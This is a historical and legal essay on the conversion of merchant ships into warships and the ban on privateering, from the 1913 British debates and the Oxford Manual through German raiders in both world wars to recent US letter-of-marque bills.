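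Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office gave him little help. Crowe said the British delegates had gone to The Hague in 1907 with instructions to oppose conversion, but he had to admit that they had found no good reasons for doing so. As the minutes summarise it, this is too sweeping. Britain had never opposed conversion in its own ports, and Grey's two objections were good reasons for wanting a new rule, though the delegates had no reason to think the rule already existed. Crowe's remark is still striking because he was a senior official speaking in private, less than two years after McKenna had told the Commons that Britain need not recognise such ships.

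Lord Haldane, the lord chancellor, saw no valid objection to conversion as long as a state did it openly and the ship remained a warship until the end of the war. This was close to the position Germany had taken in 1908. Asquith said there was some doubt about how to treat the ships and wanted definite instructions.

Crewe's three possibilities are easier to separate under the 1907 convention than the discussion suggests. A German liner that met the six conditions was not a privateer, wherever it had taken on its guns. If it attacked without meeting the conditions, Britain could perhaps have called its crew pirates. The difficult case was a ship that met the conditions but had been converted at sea. Britain had reserved the right not to recognise such a ship, but now had almost no legal argument for refusing.

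### Guns for British merchant ships

Winston Churchill, who had succeeded McKenna at the Admiralty, told the committee that the prospect of forty German merchant ships preying on British commerce was serious. He could not say for certain which ships were armed, but he had evidence that a considerable number were. He said building cruisers to deal with them would be "absurd and expensive". He thought the only direct answer was to arm British merchant ships, most of them only for defence, although the navy would take up some as cruisers.

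The Admiralty was already negotiating with the big steamship companies. It had 150 guns of 4.7-inch calibre available and proposed to pay for mounting them, provide magazines and arrange for crews from the naval reserve. Two ships already had their magazines.

McKenna, now home secretary, doubted that Germany had as many as 150 ships able to attack British trade with any hope of success, since he remembered that comparatively few could exceed 14 knots. Those ships, he said, ran to timetables, so anyone could work out where they were. Most would probably be in the North Sea at any given moment, and the rest would have passengers of many nationalities on board and too little coal and food to stay at sea indefinitely. The First Sea Lord, Prince Louis of Battenberg, replied that German liners now sailed in the South Atlantic, the China Seas and Australian waters. The Admiralty also had reason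 to believe that Germany intended to land the passengers at Trondheim in Norway.

The estimates varied widely. A month earlier, the MP Sir John Rees had claimed in the Commons that Germany could add 128 specially adapted merchant ships to its fleet in wartime, and the Admiralty's spokesman had refused to accept his figures (Hansard, 1913). Churchill's estimate of forty was more cautious, but he said he did not know which ships they were. McKenna's doubts about coal and passengers were sensible, and nobody at the meeting fully answered them.

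The Admiralty's case did not depend much on the number, however. Battenberg expected the actual losses to be fairly low, but he feared that a few early captures would start a panic, that insurance would become unaffordable or unobtainable, and that owners would then keep their ships in port. He recalled that although Britain was neutral in the Russo-Japanese War, anxious shipowners had constantly called at the Admiralty to ask where the Russian cruisers were. Churchill feared that the resulting rise in prices could cause enough disorder to force Britain into an early and disastrous peace. On this reasoning, even a handful of converted liners could do great harm, and it mattered a good deal whether they could start on the first day of a war.

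The lack of a rule against conversion at sea therefore had military consequences. Under the rule Britain had wanted, a German liner that was abroad when war began would have had to get past the British fleet to a German port before it could lawfully become a cruiser. Without the rule, it could meet a supply ship in the South Atlantic and begin stopping merchant ships the next morning. Germany might have broken such a rule, but Britain could then have asked neutral ports to refuse the ship as an unlawful raider. With no such rule and no prospect of one, Britain had to prepare for every fast liner that Germany might have armed.

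According to The Spectator, Churchill said when he presented the naval estimates in March 1913 that certain great powers had reserved the right to turn merchant ships into cruisers, and that the Admiralty had therefore arranged with leading shipowners to equip a number of first-class British liners. The Admiralty would pay all the costs except those of structural alterations.

In April Butcher asked whether Britain would arm its merchant ships indiscriminately. Churchill replied that it would arm only certain ships, in peacetime and with their owners' agreement, "for the purposes of defence only" (Hansard, 1913). These would be the ships most likely to need protection, whatever their tonnage.

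He was describing what lawyers call a defensively armed merchant ship, which carries guns to resist attack but is still legally a merchant ship. It needs no naval commander or place on the list of warships, because its crew claims no right to stop or capture other ships. The distinction depended on how the crew used the guns, which nobody could tell by looking at the ship. Owen Philipps, chairman of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, had already raised one difficulty in December 1912, when he asked the Admiralty whether a merchant ship that sought shelter in a neutral port would be worse off because it was armed.

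Because states had failed to agree on when a merchant ship became a warship, Britain put guns on ships that were meant to remain merchant ships. This was cheap, but it made merchant ships and warships harder to tell apart.

### The Oxford Manual

The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars and practitioners, meanwhile tried to fill the gap in the rules. Meeting at Oxford on 9 August 1913, it adopted a code for war at sea, the *Manual of the Laws of Naval War*, usually called the Oxford Manual. The Institute wanted states to stop capturing private property at sea altogether, but recognised that governments had not accepted this and that captures needed rules in the meantime.

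Articles 3 to 8 repeat the six conditions of 1907 almost word for word. The next two articles settle the questions the diplomats had left open. Under Article 9, a belligerent may convert a ship only in its own waters, those of an ally in the war, those of the enemy, or those of territory that one of them occupies. This excludes the high seas and neutral harbours. Article 10 forbids changing a warship back into a merchant ship during hostilities. The lawyers combined the British view on place with the stricter view on duration that Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Netherlands had favoured.

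Article 40 makes it riskier to prepare ships for conversion in peacetime. The Manual generally protects enemy merchant ships that are in port when war breaks out, or at sea and unaware of it, and lets many of them go free. But if a ship's build shows that it was meant for conversion, the opposing state may seize or requisition it, on payment of compensation, and must return it after the war. A liner with gun mountings could therefore lose its protection even if it had never fired a shot or appeared on a navy list.

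Article 12 is the most useful for understanding what the old ban meant. Like the Declaration of Paris, it forbids privateering without defining it. But it then forbids any ship, public or private, to commit acts of hostility unless it has met the conditions for a warship. The only exceptions are self-defence against an enemy vessel and, under Article 13, spontaneous defence by the inhabitants of a coast when the enemy is approaching and they have had no time to convert their boats.

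This made the 1856 declaration's failure to define privateering much less important. A lawyer no longer had to decide whether a hired, privately owned liner was a privateer. He could ask whether it had attacked anyone and, if so, whether it was under naval command and met the other conditions. On this approach, a private ship complies with the ban if it is under genuine naval control, but not if it has naval papers and its owner is still in charge. Like the 1907 conditions, the approach sets no rule on prize money or private ownership.

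The Manual did not bind any state. Governments that had ratified the Hague convention had already accepted the rules the Manual repeated from it, but Articles 9 and 10 had only the authority of the lawyers who adopted them. Germany, France and Russia had rejected a limit like Article 9 at The Hague and again in London. A court might have cited the Manual as expert opinion, though an opponent could have replied that the experts were proposing a new rule.

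Article 12 also fitted the British armed liners, since it allowed a merchant ship to use force to resist an attack by an enemy vessel. It did not specify whether a cruiser's order to stop for a search counted as an attack, or whether the merchant ship had to wait until the cruiser fired.

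## Converted cruisers in the two world wars

Hague Convention VII did not formally apply in 1914 because its general participation clause required every belligerent to be a party, and Serbia had not ratified it. Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, find that customary law governed naval warfare almost exclusively from 1914 to 1918. In the Second World War, the clause would have made the convention inapplicable by December 1941 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war.

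The navies nevertheless kept to the main conditions. German liners on raids and British liners on patrol both sailed under naval officers and naval flags. *Defensively-Armed Merchant Ships and Submarine Warfare* (Higgins, 1917) still treated the convention as the test of whether a merchant ship had become a warship. Both sides had reason to comply, because German crews without naval status risked being treated as pirates and Britain was using far more converted liners than Germany was.

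### Three German liners

The British Admiralty had expected many more German raiders than it met. Before the war it had found gun mountings on the liner *Kaiser Wilhelm II*, which had put into Southampton after a collision, and travellers back from Kiel had described naval storehouses with the names of merchant ships painted over the doors. *The Merchant Navy* (Hurd, 1921), a history based on official documents, lists nearly forty suspect German ships outside German ports when war came, and about twenty more inside them. Only four of those outside became armed cruisers. Hurd thought this was because Germany did not expect Britain to fight, or the British navy to mobilise so quickly. At the end of July the only known official orders were for German masters to make for the nearest neutral port.

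Three of the four converted far from Germany. The fourth, the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse*, sailed from home waters.

| | *Kronprinz Wilhelm* | *Cap Trafalgar* | *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 23 knots | 18 knots | 15 knots |
| Place of conversion | At sea near the Bahamas | Off Trindade, South Atlantic | Tsingtau, a German-held port in China |
| Guns | Two light guns from the cruiser *Karlsruhe* | Two 4.1-inch and six one-pounders from the gunboat *Eber* | Four 4.1-inch and lighter guns from two gunboats |
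| Commander | Paul Thierfelder | Julius Wirth | Max Thierichens |
| British ships taken | 10 | None | 5 |
| End | US internment, April 1915 | Sunk in action, 14 September 1914 | US internment, April 1915 |

The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* left New York on 3 August, the day before Britain declared war, looking like an ordinary liner. On 6 August Rear-Admiral Christopher Cradock found it taking on guns and men from the *Karlsruhe*, a regular cruiser. The two German ships fled in different directions. Cradock could follow only one and chose the *Karlsruhe*, but both ships escaped.

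For the next eight months the liner raided the shipping routes off Brazil. Thierfelder's officers handed the master of the *Indian Prince* a formal written notice, in German and English, that his ship and cargo were hostile and that he and his crew must leave. They spent the night removing the ship's coal and stores, then sank it. The master of *La Correntina*, bound for Liverpool with 3,500 tons of frozen meat for the British army, saw the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* approach slowly and reasonably took it for a British or French auxiliary cruiser, since the Allies were arming liners too. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* raised the German ensign when the two ships were half a mile apart.

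The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* was a poor fighting ship. Its gunners hit a Norwegian barque with one shot out of thirteen. To save ammunition, it rammed the *Wilfrid M.*, a small wooden sailing vessel, four times, but failed to sink it. More than three months later, a large part of the wreck drifted onto a reef near Grenada. Coal was a worse problem. The liner had to take it from the ships it captured, and lying alongside them in the ocean swell buckled nearly every plate on its port side. Reginald McKenna had told his colleagues in 1913 that converted liners would run out of fuel. He was right, but the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* operated for eight months and took ten British ships before it did.

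The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* was not a warship under the rule Britain had wanted in 1907, but because it had left Germany before the war, it could have been one under the Italian compromise, which Britain had accepted.

The *Cap Trafalgar* had also left Germany in peacetime, but its place of conversion was legally more doubtful. It sailed from Buenos Aires and met the gunboat *Eber* at Trindade, a remote Brazilian island, where the gunboat's captain transferred his guns to the liner and took command of it. If the ships lay within Brazilian waters, this was a conversion of the kind that even the French delegate at The Hague had called impermissible. The Germans also took down a dummy funnel to make the liner look British. It had captured no ships when, on 14 September, HMS *Carmania*, a Cunard liner that the Royal Navy had armed with eight 4.7-inch guns, found it near the island. The two ships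 fought for well over an hour until the *Cap Trafalgar* sank.

The *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* was converted in Tsingtau, a German-held port, so the place of its conversion raised no difficulty. It was on its way home when the navy recalled it there, landed its passengers and mail, and gave it guns from the *Luchs* and the *Tiger*. It was a disappointing raider and did not catch its first ship until 5 December. In January 1915 it stopped an American sailing ship, the *William P. Frye*, which was carrying wheat to a British port. The raider's captain, Thierichens, declared the cargo contraband and set his men to throwing it overboard. When this went too slowly, he took the American captain, his wife and their two sons safely aboard the raider and sank the ship. Germany later accepted that it owed compensation under an old treaty with the United States.

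Six weeks later, he took the *Prinz Eitel Friedrich* into Newport News, Virginia, because it needed new boilers. The American public was unwilling to welcome him, but the United States treated his ship as a warship. On 8 April it accepted his request for internment, agreeing to hold the ship and crew until the end of the war. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* arrived three days later, and the Americans interned it within two weeks.

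The United States had sided with Britain in 1907 on limiting conversion at sea, yet it treated a liner armed in the Atlantic the same way as one armed at Tsingtau. It seems to have judged ships by what they were doing. When the *Farn*, a captured British collier, entered San Juan in Puerto Rico under a lieutenant from the *Karlsruhe*, the State Department called it a naval tender and gave it twenty-four hours to leave. The *Farn* stayed longer, and the Americans interned it too.

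Britain never had to decide whether to call these crews pirates, because it captured none of the three ships. Hurd calls the *Kronprinz Wilhelm* a "corsair", an old word for a privateer, but he uses the same word for the regular cruiser *Emden* and counts the captures of both kinds of ship in one table. This is a historian's classification, not a legal ruling, but it suggests that by 1921 British officials cared little about where the liner had got its guns.

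Some of the most useful German merchant ships were never converted. The *Karlsruhe*, which took seventeen British ships, kept the *Crefeld*, the *Rio Negro* and other steamers with it. They spread out within sight of the cruiser, so together they could watch about 140 miles of sea. They also carried its coal and its prisoners, and at one point the *Crefeld* held nearly four hundred captured seamen. None of these steamers needed warship status, because the cruiser stopped the enemy ships itself. Lord Reay's abandoned class of auxiliaries would have included them.

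### Merchant seamen under naval law

Britain used its converted liners to blockade Germany. The Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which patrolled the waters between Scotland, Iceland and Greenland, began the war with eight cruisers from the early 1890s. Armed liners replaced them, eventually numbering twenty-four. According to Lilley, the squadron intercepted nearly 13,000 vessels between 1914 and 1917, and its patrols encouraged many neutral ships to call voluntarily at British examination ports.

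Each of those interceptions depended on the same change from merchant ship to warship that Germany claimed for the *Kronprinz Wilhelm*, and Britain made that claim for its own ships far more often than Germany did. British governments had complained for ten years about where other countries converted their liners, but they had good reason to defend conversion itself.

Royal Navy captains commanded the ships, with crews of naval reservists and merchant seamen. Article 4 of the 1907 convention required military discipline, but many of the merchant seamen had never joined the reserve. The Admiralty solved this with a special agreement, known by its form number as T.124. A seaman who signed it came under the Naval Discipline Act for the period of his engagement but kept merchant terms of pay. He could be tried by a naval court for refusing an order, whereas an American Line fireman on the *St.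 Louis* in 1898 apparently could not.

The arrangement satisfied the article but caused considerable friction. Men from the two services did similar work in the same ship for different pay and under different promotion rules. Lilley concludes that the navy never fully understood merchant seamen and created problems it could have avoided. He also finds that the captains built cohesive crews from men with very different experience, in dreadful weather and under threat from submarines and mines.

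In 1939 Britain again requisitioned liners, about fifty of them, with similar agreements for the crews. The ships were large targets with old guns. The *Rawalpindi* and the *Jervis Bay* were sunk fighting German capital ships, and Britain lost fifteen of these cruisers in all.

### Raiders in disguise

After 1914 the German navy switched from converting fast liners, which were conspicuous and burned too much coal, to converting freighters, which could stay at sea for months and pass for ordinary traders. The *Möwe*, built to carry bananas, made two cruises under Count Nikolaus zu Dohna-Schlodien between December 1915 and March 1917 and took about forty ships. The *Wolf*, a former cargo ship under Karl August Nerger, spent fifteen months at sea without entering a port. It captured fourteen ships, and the mines it laid off South Africa, India, Australia and New Zealand sank about the same number.

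Both ships were converted in Germany and sailed as commissioned warships, so even the strictest rule Britain sought in 1907 would have allowed them. They did much more damage than the liners armed at sea. The long dispute over where ships could be converted had concerned those that were abroad when a war began, and Britain ended that threat within months.

These raiders were harder to reconcile with Article 2, the rule on a warship's marks. Their crews hid the guns behind false bulkheads, repainted the ships at sea and flew neutral or enemy merchant flags. Customary law allowed a warship to approach under false colours if it hoisted its own before it attacked, and Article 2 set no stricter limit.

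Regular cruisers used the same freedom. The *Dresden* approached the British steamer *Hyades* under the French flag and changed to the German one at about a mile and a half. The *Emden* rigged a canvas funnel to look like a British cruiser. The *Karlsruhe* left the captured *Farn* under a British flag. The *Farn* then signalled that it had engine trouble and asked a passing British ship, the *Condor*, to stand by, which kept the *Condor* there until the cruiser arrived. Britain also used disguise, sending out naval vessels called Q-ships that looked like harmless traders to tempt submarines to the surface.

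A merchant captain who met a disguised raider had only a minute or two to check its marks, and by then he was too close to escape. The published list of warships did not help him, because the raider was not using its listed name. A neutral captain could still know who had stopped him and which government to blame, which was perhaps the least the article had to secure.

Germany sent out nine disguised raiders between 1940 and 1943, mostly cargo ships with six 5.9-inch guns, torpedo tubes and a seaplane. The case of the *Kormoran* shows how hard it was to police the rule on false flags. In November 1941 it was posing as a Dutch merchant ship off Western Australia when the cruiser HMAS *Sydney* came close to identify it. The two ships destroyed each other. The German captain maintained that he had hoisted his naval ensign before opening fire, as the law required. All 645 men on the *Sydney*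 died, so his account could not be checked against theirs.

### The trial of Helmuth von Ruckteschell

One raider captain, Helmuth von Ruckteschell, was tried for his conduct. He had served in the merchant navy between the wars, and the German navy called him up as a reserve officer in 1939. According to TracesOfWar's *Ruckteschell von Hellmuth Max*, he commanded the *Widder* from May to October 1940 and took over the *Michel* in September 1941.

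A British military court tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell in Hamburg from 5 to 21 May 1947. The law report, *Trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell*, lists five charges, all about his command of armed raiders between 1940 and 1942. Two engagements led to charges that he had kept firing when he should have stopped. Mallison and Mallison describe the one with the British ship *Davisian*. The raider's first salvo destroyed the ship's wireless aerial, and the Germans signalled that it must not use its radio. The *Davisian*'s captain stopped his engines and acknowledged the signal, but the raider fired for another fifteen minutes and wounded several men who were trying to leave the ship. The court convicted Ruchteschell, apparently because the *Davisian* had clearly surrendered. It sentenced him to ten years, later reduced to seven, and he died in a Hamburg prison in September 1948.

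The case against him did not depend on the raider's origins as a merchant ship, since a prosecutor could have brought the *Davisian* charge against the captain of a regular cruiser who had acted the same way. His conduct was also not typical. Captain Stephen Roskill, Britain's official historian of the naval war, thought all the raider captains except him had waged a legitimate form of warfare with due regard for international law.

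State status did help make someone accountable. The raider had a named naval commander who answered for how it fought, so the court knew whom to try. But it could try him only because Germany had lost. Mallison and Mallison compare such trials with the case of the American airmen and torpedo-boat crews who killed helpless Japanese survivors after the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943. Those men also served under named officers in a state's forces, but nobody investigated or charged them.

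Penalties under the old system were less severe, but victims did not have to wait for the enemy's defeat, because a privateer's own prize court could order damages during the war. Ruckteschell was tried almost seven years after he left the *Widder*. The court convicted him in the *Davisian* case, but the ship's crew received no compensation.

### Guns on ships that stayed merchant ships

The British scheme to arm merchant ships for defence, which began as a response to converted liners, was small when the war started. Thirty-nine ships carried two 4.7-inch guns each, mounted at the stern so that the crew could use them only while fleeing. One of them, *La Correntina*, had left Liverpool before the war without ammunition. Officials then unloaded the ammunition meant for it from another ship because they believed the shells would arrive too late. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm*, which had two light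 guns, captured *La Correntina* without a fight and gained two better guns, but no shells for them.

Higgins made the fullest legal case for such ships. British governments had encouraged or required merchant ships to arm since 1625, and East Indiamen carried up to thirty-eight guns. Prize courts in England, France and the United States had accepted that a belligerent's merchant ship might defend itself. In a French case about a neutral ship, the jurist Portalis distinguished a ship armed to attack from one that carried arms only for protection on a dangerous voyage.

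Higgins also argued that a neutral ship had to submit to a search because it would go free if it had done nothing wrong. An enemy merchant ship, in his view, could resist if it had any chance, because its owners would lose the ship and cargo and its crew would lose their liberty even if it was innocent.

The German reply was based on the law of land warfare. Dr Schramm, a legal adviser to the German Admiralty, argued in 1913 that merchant seamen who resisted were like civilians who fired on soldiers, and that the captor could try them as criminals. Higgins answered that the comparison failed because an invading army may not confiscate ordinary private property, and in return it expects civilians to stay out of the fighting. At sea, the enemy takes the private ship and imprisons its crew. The 1907 conference had tried to model a naval code on the land rules but found too many differences.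 Hans Wehberg, a German lawyer writing during the war, agreed that no precedent made such resistance unlawful.

Higgins clearly had the stronger case on the precedents, but his argument was weak on submarines. A cruiser could order a merchant ship to stop with little risk from the one or two guns on the merchant ship's stern, but a single hit could sink a submarine that surfaced to give the same order. Even before the war, the Dutch professor W. J. M. van Eysinga had doubted that armed merchant ships would only defend themselves, and suggested commissioning them as auxiliary warships.

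Higgins rejected this for three reasons. It would concede that merchant ships had no right to defend themselves, it would let the enemy sink them without warning, and it would stop them from trading, because neutral states did not allow belligerent warships to load cargo in their ports. The last reason shows that Britain now wanted its merchant ships to carry guns at sea and still trade freely in neutral ports, a modest form of the combination it had opposed in 1907.

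Neutral governments mostly admitted armed merchant ships to their ports. American rules of September 1914 presumed that a ship's guns were for attack unless its owners could show otherwise, for instance by carrying few guns, none larger than six inches and none towards the bow. The United States replaced these rules in March 1916 and recognised a merchant ship's right to resist capture as equal to the enemy's right to attempt it. Spain required each captain to declare in writing that his ship would not become a warship or auxiliary cruiser before it returned home. The British colonial secretary had required a similar declaration from Russian captains in 1904.

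The Dutch turned armed merchant ships away from their ports. They accepted that such a ship could lawfully defend itself, but argued that a neutral had no duty to receive a ship equipped to commit acts of war. Higgins called this position wholly unjustifiable, but it was stronger than he allowed, because a ship's right to defend itself against an enemy does not automatically give it a right to use a neutral country's harbour.

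Captain Charles Fryatt was master of the *Brussels*, a railway company's unarmed steamer on the route to the Netherlands. In March 1915 he escaped a German submarine by steering straight at it, which forced it to dive. Apart from flight, this was an unarmed ship's only defence. German warships captured the *Brussels* in June 1916. A court martial tried Fryatt as a *franc-tireur*, a civilian who fights without authority, and the Germans shot him on 27 July.

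The execution was hard to reconcile with Germany's own rules. A naval order of June 1914 treated an armed merchant ship that attacked or searched others as a pirate, but under it, crews who only resisted capture were to be prisoners of war. The order would have protected Fryatt if he had fired a gun while resisting capture. He had instead turned his ship toward the submarine, and Germany held that an order about armed ships did not cover him. The American lawyer James Brown Scott thought that a ship used to ram a submarine was a weapon, and concluded that the execution had no basis in international law.

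Some in Britain then proposed giving every such captain a naval commission. Higgins replied that a commission would add nothing to a right the captain already had. He was correct about the law, but that right had not protected Fryatt from execution.

By the next war, the claim that merchant ships were armed for defence was less convincing. A British handbook of 1938 told merchant captains that, once the enemy was sinking ships without warning, they could fire on a submarine or aircraft before it had attacked or demanded surrender. The Admiralty later told them that this condition had been met. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Germany's wartime leaders, declined to convict Admiral Karl Dönitz for his submarine campaign against British armed merchant ships, although Britain had legally kept these ships out of its navy.

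### What the raiders sank

By Hurd's count, German surface ships captured seventy-two British merchant ships in the opening months of the war. Converted liners took nineteen and regular warships fifty-three. No merchant seaman or passenger died in the captures. They did little harm to a merchant fleet that made up nearly half the world's steam tonnage, though Hurd admits that they made a deep impression on the public.

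The totals for the two wars come from the British government's 1919 return of shipping losses and from Roskill's official history. The return covers only British ships and does not separate converted cruisers from other surface warships.

| Cause of loss | British merchant ships, 1914–18 | Allied and neutral merchant ships, 1939–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Converted cruisers | Included in the next row | 133 ships, 0.83 million tons |
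| Regular surface warships | 117 ships, 0.44 million tons | 104 ships, 0.50 million tons |
| Submarines | 2,099 ships, 6.64 million tons | 2,828 ships, 14.69 million tons |
| Mines | 259 ships, 0.67 million tons | 534 ships, 1.41 million tons |
| All causes, including aircraft | 2,479 ships, 7.76 million tons | 5,150 ships, 21.57 million tons |

The row for regular warships in the second war leaves out fast torpedo boats, which sank another ninety-nine ships.

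Converted cruisers achieved more for the resources they used than regular ones did. In the second war a handful of former cargo ships sank more tonnage than Germany's battleships and cruisers. Their effect was also greater than the figures show, because hunting a single raider could occupy many warships, as a British royal commission had foreseen in 1905. Even so, they accounted for less than four per cent of the tonnage lost in the second war, and all the surface ships together caused under six per cent of British losses in the first.

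Most of these losses would still have happened if the 1856 ban on privateering had covered converted merchant ships and every government had obeyed it. Submarines caused about 85 per cent of the tonnage lost in the first war and 68 per cent in the second. They were built as state warships, with naval officers and crews and no private owner, so a rule about who may attack trade could not have covered them, however strictly it defined a privateer.

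Submarines were also worse for the people aboard the ships they attacked. The *Kronprinz Wilhelm* had room for its prisoners and made some effort to land them. A submarine was too small to hold a captured crew or to spare men to sail a prize into port, so it usually left people in open boats, and sometimes gave them no time to reach the boats. After a submarine sank the *Lusitania* in May 1915, the United States told Germany that it could not use submarines against trade without disregarding "fairness, reason, justice and humanity".

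The powers that tried to deal with submarines after the war wrote rules about conduct. Under a draft treaty of 1922, anyone in a state's service who broke the rules on attacking merchant ships could have been punished as if for piracy, even if he was obeying orders. This was a reversal, since a state commission had traditionally separated a lawful raider from a pirate. France refused to ratify and the treaty never took effect. In 1930 and again in 1936, states did accept a rule that applied equally to submarines and surface ships. Neither could sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search.

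The rule did not last long in practice. Germany copied it into its prize code, and by 17 October 1939 had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. The United States ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Mallison and Mallison argue that most of the ships had lost their protection anyway, because governments directed their voyages, sailed them in convoy and told them to fight. The lawyers who drafted the text in 1930 had recorded that a merchant ship taking part in hostilities could lose its immunity. But if that exception covers nearly every ship a government directs in wartime, the rule protects very little trade in the kind of war it was written for.

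The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 rule by ordering his submarines to sink neutral ships on sight in large areas of ocean. But it declined to base any part of his sentence on breaches of the law of submarine warfare, partly because the United States had fought the same kind of campaign in the Pacific.

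## After 1945: the definition of a warship, requisitioned ships and ships without crews

In 1958 governments met in Geneva to write down the law of the high seas. They needed a definition of a warship because their treaty gave warships immunity from foreign interference and the power to board vessels suspected of certain activities, such as piracy. They took the definition from the 1907 Hague convention on converted merchant ships, and so applied to every warship a test written for armed liners.

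### From six conditions to one sentence

Article 8 of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas defines a warship. Article 29 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats the definition with small changes.

| Subject | Hague, 1907 | High Seas, 1958 | Law of the Sea, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the state | State's direct authority, immediate control and responsibility | Ship belongs to the naval forces | Ship belongs to the armed forces |
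| Marks | Those of the country's warships | Same | Same in substance |
| Commander | Commissioned, on the list of officers of the fighting fleet | Commissioned, in the Navy List | Commissioned, in the appropriate service list or its equivalent |
| Crew | Under military discipline | Under regular naval discipline | Under regular armed forces discipline |
| Laws of war | Ship must observe them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
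| Notice of conversion | As soon as possible | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American delegates of 1907 had resented the clause on the laws of war, and its removal makes sense in a general definition.

The lack of a duty to announce a conversion matters more. A foreign official can still look up the captain's name, but neither of the later treaties requires a government to announce that a merchant ship has become a warship. Only the 1907 convention requires this, and although it is still in force, it applies only if every belligerent is a party.

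The new wording on a ship's tie to the state is shorter and less exact. "Belonging to" the naval forces could mean that the navy owns the ship, which would exclude a hired liner. It more naturally means membership, as a conscript belongs to an army, so a privately owned ship can qualify once the navy has made it part of its forces. The 1907 wording was better on this point because it made control of the ship the test.

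The 1982 changes extended the definition to ships of a coast guard or another armed service outside the regular navy, provided they belong to the country's armed forces. Neither treaty deals with where a merchant ship may become a warship or when it may change back. The diplomats left both questions open in 1909, and they are still open.

### What the United States gave up in 1961

The United States had joined neither the Declaration of Paris nor Hague Convention VII. According to Crawford, this was because American governments would renounce privateering only if states agreed to stop capturing private property at sea altogether. It had little to do with any wish to use privateers. Joseph Choate argued for such an agreement at The Hague on 28 June 1907. Twenty-one of the forty-four states voted for the proposal, including Germany, but eleven voted against it, including Britain, France, Russia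 and Japan. Without that agreement, the American delegation would not sign the convention on conversion.

The American position became untenable on 7 December 1941, when the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. It could hardly keep demanding that others spare merchant ships while sinking them on sight itself, and it no longer had a reason to withhold its consent to the ban on privateering.

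The US Navy's manuals show the change. The Navy's code of 1900 counted the crews of "all other armed vessels cruising under lawful authority" among the armed forces, which could include privateers. Its 1955 manual, *Law of Naval Warfare*, required a warship to have a naval commission, a military commander and a crew subject to military discipline. It allowed only warships and military aircraft to exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as stopping and capturing ships. The manual is an appendix to *The Law of War and Neutrality at Sea*, a study by the legal scholar Robert W. Tucker. Crawford observes that Tucker treated the rules of 1856 and 1907 as established law without indicating that his own country had refused both.

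At Geneva the American delegation called the definition of a warship "good and entirely acceptable", and nobody in the negotiations suggested that a private vessel could be one. President John F. Kennedy deposited the American ratification on 12 April 1961. Crawford concludes that the United States thereby gave up privateering by implication, apparently without anyone remarking on it. To show how far the subject had faded, he notes that privateers or privateering appear in the indexes of sixteen of the thirty-six volumes the Naval War College published in its international law series between 1901 and 1936, but not again until 1966.

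Crawford's conclusion is right as far as it goes, but it does not establish a ban on privateering. Article 8 does not mention privateering, and its definition of a warship does not forbid a government to license a ship that falls outside it. The United States accepted that such a ship would not be a warship. Its captain could not claim a warship's immunity, and a foreign navy could treat him as the master of an armed private vessel. The US Constitution still gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque. If Congress used it, American courts would follow the new statute over the older treaty, but the country would still be bound by its treaty obligations to the other parties.

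Writers on a revival of privateering tend to stress one half of this record. Arena Magazine's *a private matter* points out that the United States never bound itself to the Declaration of Paris by joining it, but expects opponents to cite the High Seas Convention. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *The Case Against Letters of Marque* replies that other countries regard the ban as customary law, which binds states without a treaty, and that the United States has followed it in its wars since 1856. A state can sometimes escape a customary rule if it objected consistently while the rule was forming. The United States could cite its refusals of 1856 and 1907 to argue this, but the manual of 1955 and the ratification of 1961 seriously weaken the argument.

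### The letter-of-marque bills of 2025 and 2026

Several members of the US Congress have recently tried to bring back letters of marque. Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* on 18 December 2025, ten months after Representative Tim Burchett introduced a House bill of the same name. Lee's bill would have the president commission "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" to seize the person and property of cartel members abroad whom the president holds responsible for aggression against the United States.

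A ship sailing under such a commission would fail the 1958 definition on nearly every point. The bill does not place the holder in the navy, and it requires neither a commissioned officer in command nor a crew under military discipline. The only safeguard it specifies is a security bond, which American privateers also had to post during the Revolution. The bill mentions no treaty. It does not specify who keeps the seized property or provide for a court to condemn it, so in that respect the holder would be under looser control than the owners of the *America* were in 1813.

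Supporters could answer that the 1856 ban concerned raids on an enemy's trade in wartime, while these commissions are aimed at criminals. That answer is somewhat persuasive for the cartel bills, but much less so for the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025 to deal with cybercrime. His bill counts foreign governments among the possible "criminal enterprises" and would let a private holder seize a foreign government's property. A government that lost a ship this way would have good reason to call the seizure privateering.

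The newest proposal, S. 5000, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026), is mainly about computers. Lee introduced it on 15 July 2026 and described the people it would license as "digital privateers", according to his office's announcement, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026). They could break into the systems of foreign targets the president names and take back assets. The president could require them to hand over up to 15 per cent of what they recovered, to pay for bounties.

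Lee's draft of the cyber act would also let holders of cyber letters operate at sea, on land, in the air or in space, if Congress ever authorises traditional letters of marque and to the extent that the president permits. The draft bars lawsuits against holders for anything their letters expressly authorise. American courts would have to apply that bar, but foreign courts would not, and a foreign warship would not have to treat a holder's vessel as a warship.

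None of these bills has become law. In July, Utah's KSL reported in *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* that the cartel bill had "yet to advance" and that the cyber bill had gone to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. By 22 September, Hardy (2026) judged in *Missed the Marque* that the cyber bill was making no progress.

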